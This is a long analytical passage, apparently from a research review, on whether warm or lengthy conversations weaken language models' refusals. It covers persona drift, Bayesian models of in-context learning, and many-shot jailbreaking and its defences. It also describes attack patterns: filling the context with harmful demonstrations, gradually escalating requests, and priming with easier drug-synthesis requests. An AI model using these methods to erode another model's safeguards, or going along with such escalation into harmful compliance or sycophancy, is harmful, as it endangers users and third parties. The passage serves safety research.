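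The interviews were friendly, with questions about childhood memories and gratitude, and ended with warm thanks. In long conversations, models refused unsafe questions more often after these interviews than after the ordinary requests, so a hundred rounds of pleasant talk need not make a model more willing to help with harm. But the interviews did not quite involve rapport in Ruth's sense, because the interviewer disclosed almost nothing and the model was speaking as someone else.

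Besides length, the type of conversation also affected how fast the characters faded. With ordinary requests, the models' portrayal had become significantly worse by round 7, but in the interviews this happened only in the final rounds. The difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with the same number of tokens. Talking about the character apparently helped the models stay in character.

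Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, found a similar return to the default in a different setting. They replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each to three models, running each model with instructions to be cold, with instructions to be sarcastic, and with no persona instructions. A judge model scored the resulting 90,000 replies on seven-point scales. The table shows the average distance between each persona's replies and the same model's default replies to the same messages, early and late in the conversation. The distance combines scores for empathic language and human-likeness for the cold persona, and scores for harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness for the sarcastic persona.

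| Model | Cold, early → late | Sarcastic, early → late |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.71 → 1.96 | 2.78 → 1.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.61 → 2.12 | 2.84 → 1.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.97 → 2.51 | 3.80 → 3.65 |

The cold persona became warmer in all three models. The sarcastic one softened a lot in two of them and hardly at all in Gemini. Dilution may not explain all of this, because a sliding window limited how much of the conversation each model could see. Once the window was full, the amount of text diluting the persona's instructions would have stopped growing. Subject matter also had an effect, since the cold persona changed about twice as much in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment.

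In both studies, long conversations brought models back towards their default behaviour. Ruth's model instead moved away from the advice it would have given in a new chat. If length generally pushes models towards the default, then something else must cause the drift away from it in warm conversations, such as the therapy-like ones in which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues saw models leave their Assistant character.

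An exception is when a limit comes from the system prompt and is stricter than the model's default, because returning to the default then means loosening. For example, a mental-health service might tell its model to stay formal and keep some distance from users. Reani and colleagues' results suggest that such a model would grow warmer over a hundred turns even if the user did nothing to encourage it. Length alone could therefore weaken a relational boundary while leaving trained refusals of harmful requests intact.

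Real conversations also suggest that the position in the conversation and the subject both matter. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined 449 sessions with a voice assistant for older adults' care, looking for replies that departed from the assistant's function, boundaries or procedure. In most types of session, such replies were rare at the start and most common in the later middle. Their rate peaked at 20% in mental-health check-ins and 30% in check-ins about memory and thinking, but never exceeded 11% in social-wellness sessions. The analysis was exploratory, and the assistant's tasks differed between types of session, so the rate may have been low in the social ones only because the assistant had fewer chances to make such replies.

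### Drift without emotion

Things other than warmth can also move a model away from its default. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on a real programming session of 1,242 user turns. At 12 points, they copied the conversation, asked an unrelated question in the copy and then discarded the copy. One question was about the model's favourite programming language. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but answer "Python" after the coding session.

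The researchers compared these answers with ones given after meaningless filler, similar to lorem ipsum, with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. A judge model rated how assistant-like each answer was, from 0 to 3. In 17 of the 23 models, the rating was at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. Length alone can't explain this gap, since the lengths matched. Emotion probably doesn't explain it either, because the conversation was about debugging software.

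This doesn't necessarily conflict with Lu, Gallagher and colleagues' finding that coding conversations largely kept models near the Assistant character. They measured activations, whereas Ding and colleagues rated written answers, and a model can name a favourite language without otherwise changing character much. The test also didn't directly measure refusals or agreement with false beliefs.

When Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly afterwards. The rapport hypothesis predicts that the effect grows with the number of turns, at least for a while, so this pattern looks more like a quick response to the kind of conversation than gradual learning. Sessions in shuffled order and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers by a comparable amount, but text without content did not.

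The size of the effect across the 57 sessions is uncertain. The average shift was 0.165 points in the main judge model's scores, but there was no clear shift in the combined scores of two judges from different companies. Differences between models were more stable. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

If length caused the drift, we might expect compaction, which replaces the history with a summary, to reverse it. Across 169 compactions, the average change was close to zero, at −0.03 points. This is only modest evidence against length, because the researchers mostly showed models a fixed window of about 30,000 characters rather than the whole history. But the result does mean that a developer can't rely on compaction to return a model to its default. A summary of Ruth's evening might leave out most of the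 words and still describe her as someone who trusts the model more than her doctor.

Comparing a warm conversation with filler of the same length would rule out length as the cause of a looser reply. But the cause could still be meaningful content rather than warmth, since ordinary coding work can also shift a model's answers relative to filler. A test of rapport therefore needs a neutral conversation with real content for comparison.

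## How do examples in a conversation change a model's behaviour?

Length alone mostly moves a model back towards its default behaviour, so a move away from the default has to come from the conversation's content. The rapport hypothesis explains this move using research on in-context learning, much of which treats the text in the context as evidence. On this account, a model behaves as if it were unsure which kind of assistant is speaking, and each exchange changes how probable the different kinds are.

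### Odds and evidence

Let $c$ be the latent concept "this assistant is permissive" and $c'$ the alternative, "this assistant is careful". Let $x$ be the conversation so far. By Bayes' theorem,

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,p(c)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(c' \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c')\,p(c')}{p(x)}.$$

The prior, $p(c)$, is the probability of a permissive assistant before the conversation starts. The likelihood, $p(x \mid c)$, is the probability that a conversation with a permissive assistant would have gone this way. Dividing the first equation by the second cancels $p(x)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

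$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the log-likelihood ratio of the context. With natural logarithms, log-odds of 0 mean an even chance and log-odds of −6 mean about 1 in 400. The probability for log-odds $L$ is $1/(1+e^{-L})$, which follows an S-shaped curve as $L$ rises.

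The likelihood ratio is also a sum over turns, where $x_i$ is turn $i$ and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it:

$$\log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')} = \sum_i \log \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c')}$$

A reply raises the odds that the assistant is permissive only if a permissive assistant was more likely than a careful one to write it. When Ruth mentions that she slept badly and the model answers kindly, the reply is almost no evidence of permissiveness, however warm it is, because a careful assistant would have been about as likely to write it. When she says the model understands her better than her doctor does and it just thanks her, the reply is stronger evidence, because a careful assistant would probably have said something in the doctor's favour.

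### Why later examples count for less

If every example carried the same weight, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples. In practice it seems to grow more slowly. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, measured this for an attack that fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant goes along with harmful requests. They tracked the negative log-probability of a harmful reply, which falls as the reply becomes more likely, and found that it followed a power law in the number of examples $n$:

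$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $C$ sets the curve's starting height, $\alpha$ the speed of learning and $K$ the floor. Larger models had larger exponents, so they learned faster from the same examples. Performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense questions, followed similar power laws, which is some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. The models are old, so the shape of the curve is more useful here than the success rates.

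Bigelow and colleagues built this slowdown into the Bayesian account. If the $n$th example adds $A n^{-\alpha}$ to the log-odds, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then $N$ examples together add about

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} A n^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{A}{1-\alpha} N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1/2$, for instance, the evidence grows as the square root of $N$, and doubling it takes four times as many examples.

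They also added activation steering to the same equation. Suppose that a concept corresponds to a direction in the model's activations, and that the log-odds of the concept rise in a straight line as an activation moves along that direction. Pushing the activation a fixed distance then adds a fixed amount to the log-odds, whatever the text says. The full model is

$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = a m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

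where $b$ is the prior log-odds, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $a$ is its effect per unit. Steering therefore acts like a change in the prior, while examples accumulate on top of it. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the concept becomes more likely than not:

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a m + b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

### How well the formula predicts behaviour

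The main tests used five personas: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist, and someone who thinks life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The persona would answer yes to half of them, so a model couldn't match it by always agreeing. The researchers tried 25 context lengths, from 0 to 128 examples, and 33 steering strengths, with 100 random sequences of examples at each setting. They recorded the probabilities that Llama-3.1-8B gave to "Yes" and "No".

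With $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ fitted to part of the data, the formula's predictions for the rest correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The predicted crossover points $N^*$ correlated with the measured ones at 0.97. The formula did about as well on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which often took on a persona after only a few examples. The correlation was 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news.

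These correlations are impressive, but the test was fairly easy. The held-out data used different steering strengths but the same personas and range of context lengths. The researchers also chose personas they expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, and every example in a context demonstrated the same persona. So the formula summarises very well what happens when a context is full of explicit, consistent demonstrations.

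The formula also has limits that matter for imitating rapport by steering. Under very strong steering, the answers drifted back towards chance even with many examples in the context. In one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The derivation also assumes that different concepts have nearly independent directions, which isn't always true. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) found in *Stories in Space* that steering a model towards sadness also changed its measured belief in anger. Steering towards warmth could likewise affect other concepts.

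### A worked example

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the prior log-odds of permissiveness are −6, there is no steering, and the evidence from $N$ examples is $\sqrt{N}$.

| Examples | Evidence | Log-odds | Probability of "permissive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −6 | 0.25% |
| 4 | 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 8 | +2 | 88% |
| 100 | 10 | +4 | 98% |

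The odds become even after 36 examples. The probability barely moves at first, then climbs steeply, then levels off, although each new example adds less evidence than the one before. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the gap left for the examples to close shrinks from 6 to 4, and the odds become even after 16 examples. Steering supplies a third of the evidence but saves more than half of the examples, because the later examples add the least evidence.

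A kind reply about a bad night's sleep might be twenty times weaker as evidence than an explicit demonstration of breaking a rule. The evidence from $N$ such replies would then be $0.05\sqrt{N}$, and even odds would require $\sqrt{N} = 120$, or 14,400 examples. At 150 tokens a turn, that conversation would be more than twice as long as the largest context window Anthropic offers. Ruth's twenty turns would raise the probability from 0.25% to 0.31%, whereas twenty turns of the stronger evidence would raise it to about 18%.

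The number of supportive turns therefore matters far less than what each one indicates about permissiveness. If a kind reply is slightly more typical of a careful assistant than of a permissive one, it is evidence against permissiveness, and a longer conversation made up of such replies makes a looser reply less likely. A single reply in which the model has already relaxed a limit could also be stronger evidence than the rest of the conversation combined.

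A behaviour's starting rate also affects how much a conversation visibly changes it, which may explain part of the difference between the four outcomes. In Jain and Park's experiment, students' real conversations raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of sycophantic replies from 30% to 42%, a shift of about 0.5 in log-odds. The same shift would raise a probability of 0.25% only to about 0.4%, a change most experiments would miss. A history could therefore shift the log-odds of sycophancy and harmful compliance equally but visibly change only sycophancy, because its starting rate is much closer to 50%.

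All of this treats permissiveness as the thing the model infers, which suits explanation A, learning from demonstrations of compliance. If the model instead infers a friendship (explanation B), warm turns are strong evidence, and the weak link comes afterwards:

$$P(\text{looser reply} \mid x) = P(\text{looser} \mid \text{friend})\,p(\text{friend} \mid x) + P(\text{looser} \mid \text{not friend})\,p(\text{not friend} \mid x)$$

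Suppose a friend gives the looser reply 10% of the time and a stranger 1%. A few affectionate turns could make it nearly certain that the conversation is between friends, and the rate would then rise from 1% to 10% and stay there. Under explanation B, we would expect the rate to rise early and level off low, whereas under A it should rise slowly and could in principle go much higher.

### What post-training changes

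Safety training could make a model harder to loosen by lowering its starting point, $b$, or by making it learn less from each example (a smaller $\gamma$ or a larger $\alpha$ in Bigelow and colleagues' formula). A lower starting point only increases the number of examples needed to change the model's behaviour.

Early evidence suggested that training makes a model less likely to give a harmful reply initially, but does not slow its learning from harmful examples in the context. When Anil and colleagues followed models through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, harmful replies became less likely with no examples in the context, but the exponent of the power law, which reflects the speed of that learning, did not fall.

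Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Their law for the probability of the next example, after $n$ examples of the same behaviour, is

$$P_n = w_n P^+ + (1 - w_n) P^-, \qquad \log \frac{w_n}{1 - w_n} = \log \frac{\rho^+}{\rho^-} + K n \log \frac{P^+}{P^-},$$

where $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the priors of the demonstrated behaviour and its alternative, $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities each gives to such an example, and $K$ is how much one example counts. The weight $w_n$ is the posterior probability of the demonstrated behaviour after $n$ examples. They fitted this law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. The training lowered the prior of harmful answers and of three unsafe personas. With enough examples, though, the posterior probability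 of these behaviours still rose to its maximum.

The toy models were small networks trained on artificial text from five sources. Modest supervised fine-tuning on one source mostly changed the priors. A form of preference optimisation also changed how well the networks reproduced every source, including the one it was meant to favour, and the law then fitted less well.

Later work shows that training can slow the learning itself. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were ordinary chats, and others were many-shot attacks that ended with the assistant behaving properly. In attacks that demonstrated insults, the slope of the power law went from −0.013 to 0.001, so further examples no longer made an insult more likely. At the longest attacks they tried, usually 48 examples, the fine-tuning essentially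 eliminated inappropriate replies, and the model could still learn harmless patterns from its context. In the 2024 study, training directly against the attack failed to stop it at long enough contexts. The newer result covers much shorter contexts, so the two may conflict less than they seem to.

Training may also change how abruptly a model tips from one behaviour to another. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught small transformers (the type of network behind chat models) to predict labels that followed simple hidden rules, then trained them further. Removing one type of rule from the data cut the prior probability the networks implicitly gave it from 0.25 to about 1 in 25 million. Rewarding the networks for the probability they placed on the correct label did not change that prior, but it multiplied their log-odds by eight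 to ten, which made their predictions far more extreme. It isn't clear that this carries over to chat models, because in the full-sized language models the researchers tested, a common form of reinforcement learning changed none of the measures of how predictions responded to evidence.

Training may matter most for rapport by changing what a message counts as evidence for. OpenAI has described training ChatGPT to take earlier signs of distress into account. In Bayesian terms, such training could make a confiding message evidence for caution, and twenty of them would then make the policy stricter. Training against many-shot attacks gives no reason to expect the same effect, because a warm conversation contains none of the harmful demonstrations that the model learned to resist.

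### What could do this inside the network

The formulas relate a conversation to a reply but don't describe how the model produces that reply. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one could operate at once.

The simplest mechanism involves induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier point in the context resembling the current one and make whatever came next there more likely to come next here. If the name "Mrs Dalloway" has already appeared, they make "Dalloway" more likely after another "Mrs". In a chat, every reply follows the same marker for the start of the assistant's turn, so if the last twenty replies opened with reassurance, these heads would make the next one more likely to do the same. Anil and colleagues analysed two simplified mechanisms based on induction heads, and both produced power laws like the ones they had measured, but they left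 it to others to look for these mechanisms in real models.

Copying could explain why a model that has praised Ruth's honesty would begin its last reply by saying it is proud of her. But if the model had only ever been kind, the conversation would contain no dangerous instructions to copy, so copying wouldn't easily explain why it started giving them.

A more abstract mechanism involves task vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that represent what it is supposed to be doing. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define the task vector $\theta_k$ as the average activation during task $k$, after a long context, minus the average over all tasks. While the model is still uncertain, they propose that its activation $h_t$ at token $t$ is roughly a mixture:

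$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k + \nu_{s_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ represents the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are never negative and add up to one. If the network is doing Bayesian inference, each weight $\beta_{t,k}$ should equal the probability of task $k$ given the text so far.

They tested this on small transformers trained from scratch. In one experiment, each sequence recorded the rolls of one of three loaded dice, and the network had to predict the next roll without being told which die was used. The probability of each die after any number of rolls can be calculated exactly, and the network's internal weights for the three dice closely matched these probabilities. The researchers then replaced those weights with random mixtures. The network's predictions moved towards those implied by the new mixture, with the average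 gap (Kullback–Leibler divergence) falling from 0.11 to 0.03. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to behaviour, because changing the supposed belief changed the predictions.

The evidence is thinner for chat models. Using the persona data Bigelow and colleagues had used, Yan and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 statements from one of three personas and read off the weights in an early layer. The weight on the right persona rose from a third to 0.95. The researchers describe this result as qualitative because nobody can calculate the correct probabilities for a persona and because they didn't alter the weights in this case.

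This simple account also fails for some kinds of text. Yan and colleagues trained a network on sequences with hidden brackets, where the right continuation could depend on a bracket opened at any earlier point. They could often infer little about the network's activations from the task and the last few brackets. Conversations may be partly like this. What Ruth means by "tonight" depends on what she said about the tablets much earlier, and a running estimate of the assistant's character would not include that detail.

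### Context as temporary fine-tuning

Another proposal is that reading examples has nearly the same effect as training on them. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training answers more likely, which changes the activations for later questions. Examples in the context leave the weights fixed, but attention and the layers after it may shift the activations in much the same direction while the examples remain there.

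Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a shift in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They took a harmful question that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses when asked alone and put between 1 and 16 harmful demonstrations before it. They then plotted its activations on a two-dimensional map built from ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. With one demonstration, the question lay among the harmful prompts, in the region associated with refusal. It moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and with 16 it lay among the harmless prompts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same progression.

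The measurement is more convincing than the explanation. In their first-order approximation, the shift in the activation $Z$ for a question $q$ is

$$\Delta Z(q) \approx -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta Z(q)\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_i,$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the model's weights, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the training loss on demonstration $i$ and $\eta$ acts as a learning rate. Because of the division by $N$, this is an average over the demonstrations. Sixteen similar demonstrations would shift the activation about as far as one, unless $\eta$ grew with their number. The formula by itself therefore doesn't account for the steady movement that the researchers observed.

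They also used the idea to build a defence, SafeEnd, which adds one example of a harmful request being refused. After 32 harmful demonstrations, Llama answered 63.5% of harmful questions. Placing the safe example last, after the question itself, reduced that to 4.2%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were much harder to attack this way, at about 10% without the defence, and SafeEnd brought both below 5%. The researchers attribute the recovery to the activations shifting back towards refusal, but they measured the recovery only in the models' answers.

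That shift can't happen quite as they describe it. In a model like Llama, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so an example placed after a question can't alter the activations at the question. It can only affect what comes later, including the reply. The example hardly changed the model's rate of needless refusals on one test (9.0% without it, 9.2% with it), which suggests that the model isn't just repeating the last refusal it read, since it would then refuse harmless questions too.

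The safe example's effect depended heavily on its position. At the start of the context, it lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 63.5% to 58.0%, and in the middle to 42.5%. Its effect in log-odds was about sixteen times as large at the end as at the start. The simple Bayesian formula can't account for this, because it counts examples without regard to their order. The result suggests that recent text can outweigh a long history, which favours the latest message (explanation C) over slow accumulation. The last few lines of a long, friendly chat may therefore matter more than the rest of it. A single reminder of a limit just before the reply may then undo much of the effect of what came before, at least when the question is plainly harmful.

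### Does the network compute beliefs?

The main objection to the Bayesian account is that a good fit to behaviour doesn't show that the network represents beliefs and updates them. Many processes produce an S-shaped curve, and a formula with four adjustable numbers can follow most of them. Arora and colleagues make this point about their own results. Across seven real models, their Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve with no Bayesian interpretation and 0.168 for a power law. The Bayesian law predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5% better than the others did, but only on the artificial data. They conclude that Bayesian learning is compatible with how real models behave, but that they haven't proved it.

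The two Bayesian formulas differ in how quickly the log-odds grow: in proportion to the number of examples in the law of Arora and colleagues, and more slowly in that of Bigelow and colleagues. Each formula fits the data it was made for. The choice between them hardly matters for short contexts, but it matters a great deal when the evidence is weak. In the worked example, if the log-odds grew in proportion and 36 strong examples were still enough to reach even odds, examples twenty times weaker would get there after 720 turns instead of 14,400. A devoted user could reach 720 turns in one conversation. A curve fitted to 128 explicit demonstrations is therefore not a sound basis for predicting the effect of thousands of mildly suggestive turns.

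Li, Chen and colleagues tested the objection directly. Their puzzles had 16 positions, each labelled 0 or 1. Most labels fitted a simple rule, that every position from some point upwards is labelled 1, but a few at the top end didn't. These exceptions could be noise, or they could follow a richer rule in which the 1s stop again further up, which would also predict the labels of positions not yet seen. The researchers compared pairs of histories that fitted the simple rule equally well, where only one history supported the richer rule. For each pair, they calculated how much an ideal Bayesian's predictions would differ between the two histories.

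When shown three exceptions, fourteen language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters made only 9% to 43% of that shift. An ideal Bayesian would have made more than 80% of it even with a prior of just 0.5% for the richer rule, and no choice of prior matched any of the models' response curves. The models reacted to the exceptions without inferring the rule that explained them. Small transformers trained on these puzzles did behave much like an ideal Bayesian, so the architecture doesn't prevent it. Label puzzles are very different from conversations, and personas are far more familiar to a language model than intervals on a line. But we can't assume a general model weighs evidence correctly just because it responds to it.

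This objection doesn't rule out the rapport hypothesis, which requires only that warm turns raise the log-odds of a looser reply and keep raising them as they accumulate. That could be true whether the network infers a character, copies its earlier replies or undergoes something like temporary fine-tuning.

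## Do harmless, helpful exchanges make a model answer harmful requests?

In most turns of a supportive conversation, including Ruth's, the model complies with a harmless request. If models learn from compliance in general (explanation A), these turns should make them more likely to answer a harmful request later. The Bayesian account doesn't necessarily predict this. Dai and Patel ran the closest existing test, but their harmless examples were ordinary tasks with no emotional support.

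### Three ways to count examples

Dai and Patel filled the context with $N_b$ benign demonstrations, in which the assistant answers a harmless request, and $N_h$ harmful ones, in which it answers a harmful request. They then asked a new harmful question and recorded whether the model refused. They compared three hypotheses about how the probability of compliance, $P$, depends on $N_b$ and $N_h$.

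The total-count hypothesis, the purest form of explanation A, is that $P = f(N_b + N_h)$. Under this hypothesis, the model learns that "the assistant complies", and an answered question about cooking counts as much as an answered question about weapons. Swapping harmless examples for harmful ones should therefore not change $P$ if the total stays the same.

Under the harmful-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_h)$. The model already answers harmless requests, so another example of it doing so adds no information. Compliance should rise with the number of harmful examples and stay level as harmless ones accumulate.

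Under the joint-count hypothesis, $P = f(N_b, N_h)$, so both kinds matter, though not equally. Harmless examples might make the model more cooperative in general and so increase harmful compliance, which Dai and Patel call amplification. Or they might strengthen the impression of a helpful and harmless assistant and so reduce it, which they call dilution. (Attention dilution is a different idea.)

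They tested four open models on 1,404 harmful questions from three public benchmarks, with two random draws of examples for each question. The harmless requests came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. A version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed wrote the answers in both kinds of example. The examples appeared as earlier turns of the conversation, and a classifier judged whether each final reply was a refusal.

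### What the harmless examples did

The composition test used contexts of 4 to 128 examples, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with the harmful share. The differences between shares were statistically significant at every context size, which rules out the total-count hypothesis for these three models.

GPT-OSS-20B refused at a fairly steady rate whatever the examples were. The test still detected some differences in its larger contexts, so Dai and Patel reject the total-count hypothesis for this model too. Those differences disappeared with another set of harmless examples, but that gives the hypothesis little support, because a model that hardly responds to examples hasn't learned a general rule of compliance from them.

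To choose between the other two hypotheses, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful examples at 8, 16 or 32 and varied the number of harmless ones. They then fitted a logistic regression to the results:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log(N_h + 1) + \beta_2 \log(N_b + 1)$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures the effect of harmless examples. A value near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value indicates amplification and a negative value indicates dilution. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of compliance are proportional to $(N_b + 1)^{\beta_2}$, so going from 0 to 127 harmless examples (an illustrative number that keeps the arithmetic simple) multiplies the odds by $128^{\beta_2}$. The table shows this multiplier for each model, along with the model's compliance rate with no examples in the context.

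| Model | Compliance with no examples | $\beta_2$ | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 | 0.38 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 | 1.17 |

For Llama, a multiplier of 0.42 would reduce a 50% compliance rate to about 30%. For GPT-OSS, a multiplier of 1.17 would raise a 10.3% rate to about 11.8%. So harmless examples made two models considerably stricter and one very slightly looser, and had no clear effect on the fourth.

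The logarithm also means that early examples matter most. The first harmless example doubles $N_b + 1$, and it takes another 64 to double it when there are already 63. Twenty harmless turns, as many as Ruth had, would multiply the odds of compliance by 0.58 in Llama and 1.10 in GPT-OSS. A 5% chance would become about 3% and 5.5%, respectively. These figures are extrapolations, because every context in the regression also contained at least eight harmful examples and Ruth's conversation contains none.

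One result suggests that harmless examples can make Llama refuse more often, beyond cancelling the influence of harmful ones. With 64 answered requests in the context, Llama's compliance was 17.0 points above its no-example rate when 48 of them were harmful and 7.0 points above when 32 were. When 16 were harmful and 48 harmless, compliance was 10.5 points below the no-example rate, which cancellation alone would not explain.

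Dai and Patel suggest that the harmless examples reinforce a "helpful and harmless" persona. That fits the result, but length might also contribute, since Hadeliya and colleagues found that padding alone made GPT-4.1-nano refuse more often. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the three contexts contained the same number of examples but had very different effects.

The topic and style of the harmless requests made little difference to this pattern. Dai and Patel repeated the composition test with requests that sound dangerous but aren't, and with rewritten versions of the harmful requests that kept the sentence structure but changed the subject, such as instructions for building a PC instead of a bomb. Llama, OLMo and Gemma again complied more as the harmful share rose. Their compliance depended mainly on whether the assistant had answered a request that was actually harmful.

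### Contexts with no harmful examples

Experiments that use only harmless examples are closer to Ruth's case. In *Enhancing the Safety of Medical Vision-Language Models by Synthetic Demonstrations*, Xue, Abbasi-Asl and Pedarsani (2026) tested two models that answer questions about medical images. With 16 harmless questions and helpful answers in the context, the older model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 72.6% to 60.8%, and the newer one's from 61.5% to 56.9%. Neither model became looser at 16 examples, but the size of the change is uncertain because both models had weak limits to begin with and the researchers identified refusals by looking for words such as "sorry".

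A single harmless exchange can make newer commercial models much less likely to comply with the next request. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), Jordan tested nine of these models with 60 requests to name an institution of a given kind that deserved a particular criticism, which the models sometimes declined to do. All nine complied less often when they had first answered a neutral factual question about the same kind of institution. The average drop was 17.8 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5's compliance rate fell from 29.3% to 10.8%.

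A factual answer may set an impartial tone that the model then maintains. If so, the result is weak evidence about how models handle requests for dangerous instructions, because the requests tested were for contentious opinions. It is still evidence against the idea that granting any request makes a model more likely to grant the next one.

Another of Jordan's conditions counts against the idea that complying makes a model more likely to comply again and refusing makes it more likely to refuse again. When a model had just refused an exaggerated version of the same request, four of the five Anthropic models complied with the modest version more often than when they received it alone. Opus 5's rate more than doubled, to 65.8%. The earlier refusal did lower compliance in the fifth Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, and in GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

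In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, however, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that long contexts of safe questions and answers weakened refusals in Llama models at least as much as harmful ones did. They attribute this mainly to the length of the context. But their prompts also contained an instruction meant to override the model's limits.

*ALTSTEER* (2026), a paper on steering models towards more constructive refusals, reports a smaller effect. Its method uses a signal in the model's activations to detect requests that call for a refusal. The signal detected 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first. This small drop after only one exchange is in the direction explanation A predicts, but the test didn't measure whether the model answered the requests.

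The strongest evidence that an earlier answer can make a model more compliant comes from cases where the earlier request was much closer to the harmful one. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three reasoning models for help making regulated drugs. On average, the models complied 47% of the time when asked directly and 83% of the time when the conversation already contained an answer to an easier request of the same kind.

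One of those models, GPT-5 mini, allows a closer comparison because Jordan used the same version. An answer to a related drug request raised the share of replies that weren't refusals from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's test, an answer to a neutral factual question lowered compliance from 46.0% to 11.5%. The final requests differed, so the two results don't measure the same thing. Still, the model became much looser in one test and much stricter in the other, so the presence of an earlier answer can't by itself explain the changes.

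Whether a supportive chat makes a harmful request easier to grant therefore depends on how close the earlier requests come to it. A user might ask for help guessing what a former partner is thinking, then interpreting their messages, then finding out where they are. These requests come gradually closer to asking how to get into the former partner's phone, whereas talking about sleep and a quarrel with a sister does not. The conversation could be warm throughout, but the warmth wouldn't be what made the last request easier to grant.

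### Where training separates kindness from leniency

OLMo's developers publish intermediate versions of the model from its training, so Dai and Patel could see when it stopped generalising from harmless compliance to harmful compliance. They repeated the regression on the version saved after supervised fine-tuning and on the next version, saved after preference optimisation.

After supervised fine-tuning, $\beta_2$ was +0.092. Going from 0 to 127 harmless examples would multiply the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.56, raising a 50% rate to 61%. So explanation A was partly right at this stage, since each harmless request the assistant granted made the model a little more likely to grant a harmful one. After preference optimisation, the coefficient was −0.011 and no longer significant. It barely changed in the finished model, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

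The finished model's p-value of 0.11 implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.026 to +0.003, so any remaining amplification is tiny if the regression's assumptions hold.

Dai and Patel interpret the early result as a sign that refusal was entangled with general cooperativeness. Such a model behaves as if it had a single setting for how obliging to be, for both harmless and harmful requests, and examples of obliging answers turn it up. Supervised fine-tuning could plausibly produce this, because it gives the model only good replies to imitate. In preference optimisation, a refusal is sometimes the better of the two replies, so the model has to learn to oblige some requests and refuse others.

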